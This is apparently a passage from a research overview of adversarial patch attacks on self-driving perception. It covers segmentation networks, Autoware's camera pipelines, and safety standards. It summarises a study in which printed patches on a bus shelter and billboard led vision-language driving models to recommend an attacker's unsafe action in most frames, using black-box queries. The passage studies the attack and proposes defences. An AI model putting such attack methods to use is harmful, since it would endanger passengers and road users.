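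Faint noise made separately for each image did far more damage, lowering the four scores by 40% to 80%. As with segmentation, a patch is severely limited when it has to work in many scenes. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest adding a fixed geometric check between the network and the car's controls, to reject paths that would lead to a collision. Such a check would need reliable information about the surroundings, preferably from a sensor that the patch can't affect.

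Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, report stronger effects on another kind of planner. In the CARLA simulator, they placed patches on a bus shelter and a billboard to attack three vision-language models, which describe the scene in words and recommend an action. The models recommended the attacker's unsafe action in 74% to 76% of frames, compared with 4% to 6% normally. These figures count recommendations, not crashes. The failures lasted six to eight sampled frames on average, or three to four seconds, so waiting for the next frame would not correct them. The attack needed about 6,000 queries per patch but no access to the models' weights.

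### Camera segmentation in use in 2026

Autoware's main system makes little use of camera segmentation, though Autoware still lists the filter described above among its ways of combining cameras and lidar. The label map comes from a version of YOLOX, a detector that, according to TIER IV's *autoware_tensorrt_yolox*, can output a segmentation mask along with its boxes. The September 2026 change log in ROS Index's *autoware_internal_perception_msgs* records that the developers abandoned a plan to add a second camera network, which would have outlined individual objects. Autoware can also segment lidar points, but a flat printed pattern hardly changes the shapes that lidar measures.

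Segmentation has a larger role in Vision Pilot, a separate Autoware project for driver assistance, where a person still supervises the car. Autoware Foundation's *Introducing Lite Models* describes two of its networks: SceneSeg, which segments the scene, and EgoLanes, which segments lanes. The Lite versions run on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small low-power computer:

| Network | Operations (billions) | Frames/s |
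|---|---|---|
| SceneSeg | 224 | 10.2 |
| SceneSeg Lite | 7.8 | 87.6 |
| EgoLanes | 119 | 20.5 |
| EgoLanes Lite | 6.1 | 104.3 |

The developers replaced the decoder with a lighter one and moved from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers, so the gain in speed comes from both changes. They kept a context module that gathers information at several scales. The announcement says the Lite versions are as accurate as the originals but gives no scores.

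These networks are close to what a car might use, but none of the patch experiments covered them. Since the code is open, anyone could repeat the Pisa tests on the 8-bit versions.

Even here, separate segmentation may become less important. AMD's *Advancing Open Autonomous Driving Perception at Scale* announces a partnership with the Autoware Foundation, initially focused on AutoDrive, a single network for the whole driving task.

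Much less is known about cars on sale. Wang and colleagues describe commercial traffic-sign systems as closed-source, with no general way to reverse-engineer them, and the same is probably true of segmentation systems. It is unclear which segmentation networks, if any, Tesla, Waymo and Mobileye use in their current vehicles, and whether the planner uses the labels or the companies use them only for training.

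### Standards and rules

UN Regulation No. 155 covers vehicle cybersecurity, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It is not clear whether either calls for tests against physical attacks, such as patches printed on posters, so compliance shouldn't be taken as evidence that a car has passed such a test.

A poster attack is also hard to classify as a security or a safety problem, because the attacker never touches the car's computers. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, connect such attacks to the safety of the intended functionality, the branch of car safety that covers harm caused by systems that are not broken. An older technical report, ISO/TR 4804, has an appendix on the safety of neural networks, but Cheng and colleagues note that its detailed example is 3D object detection, not segmentation.
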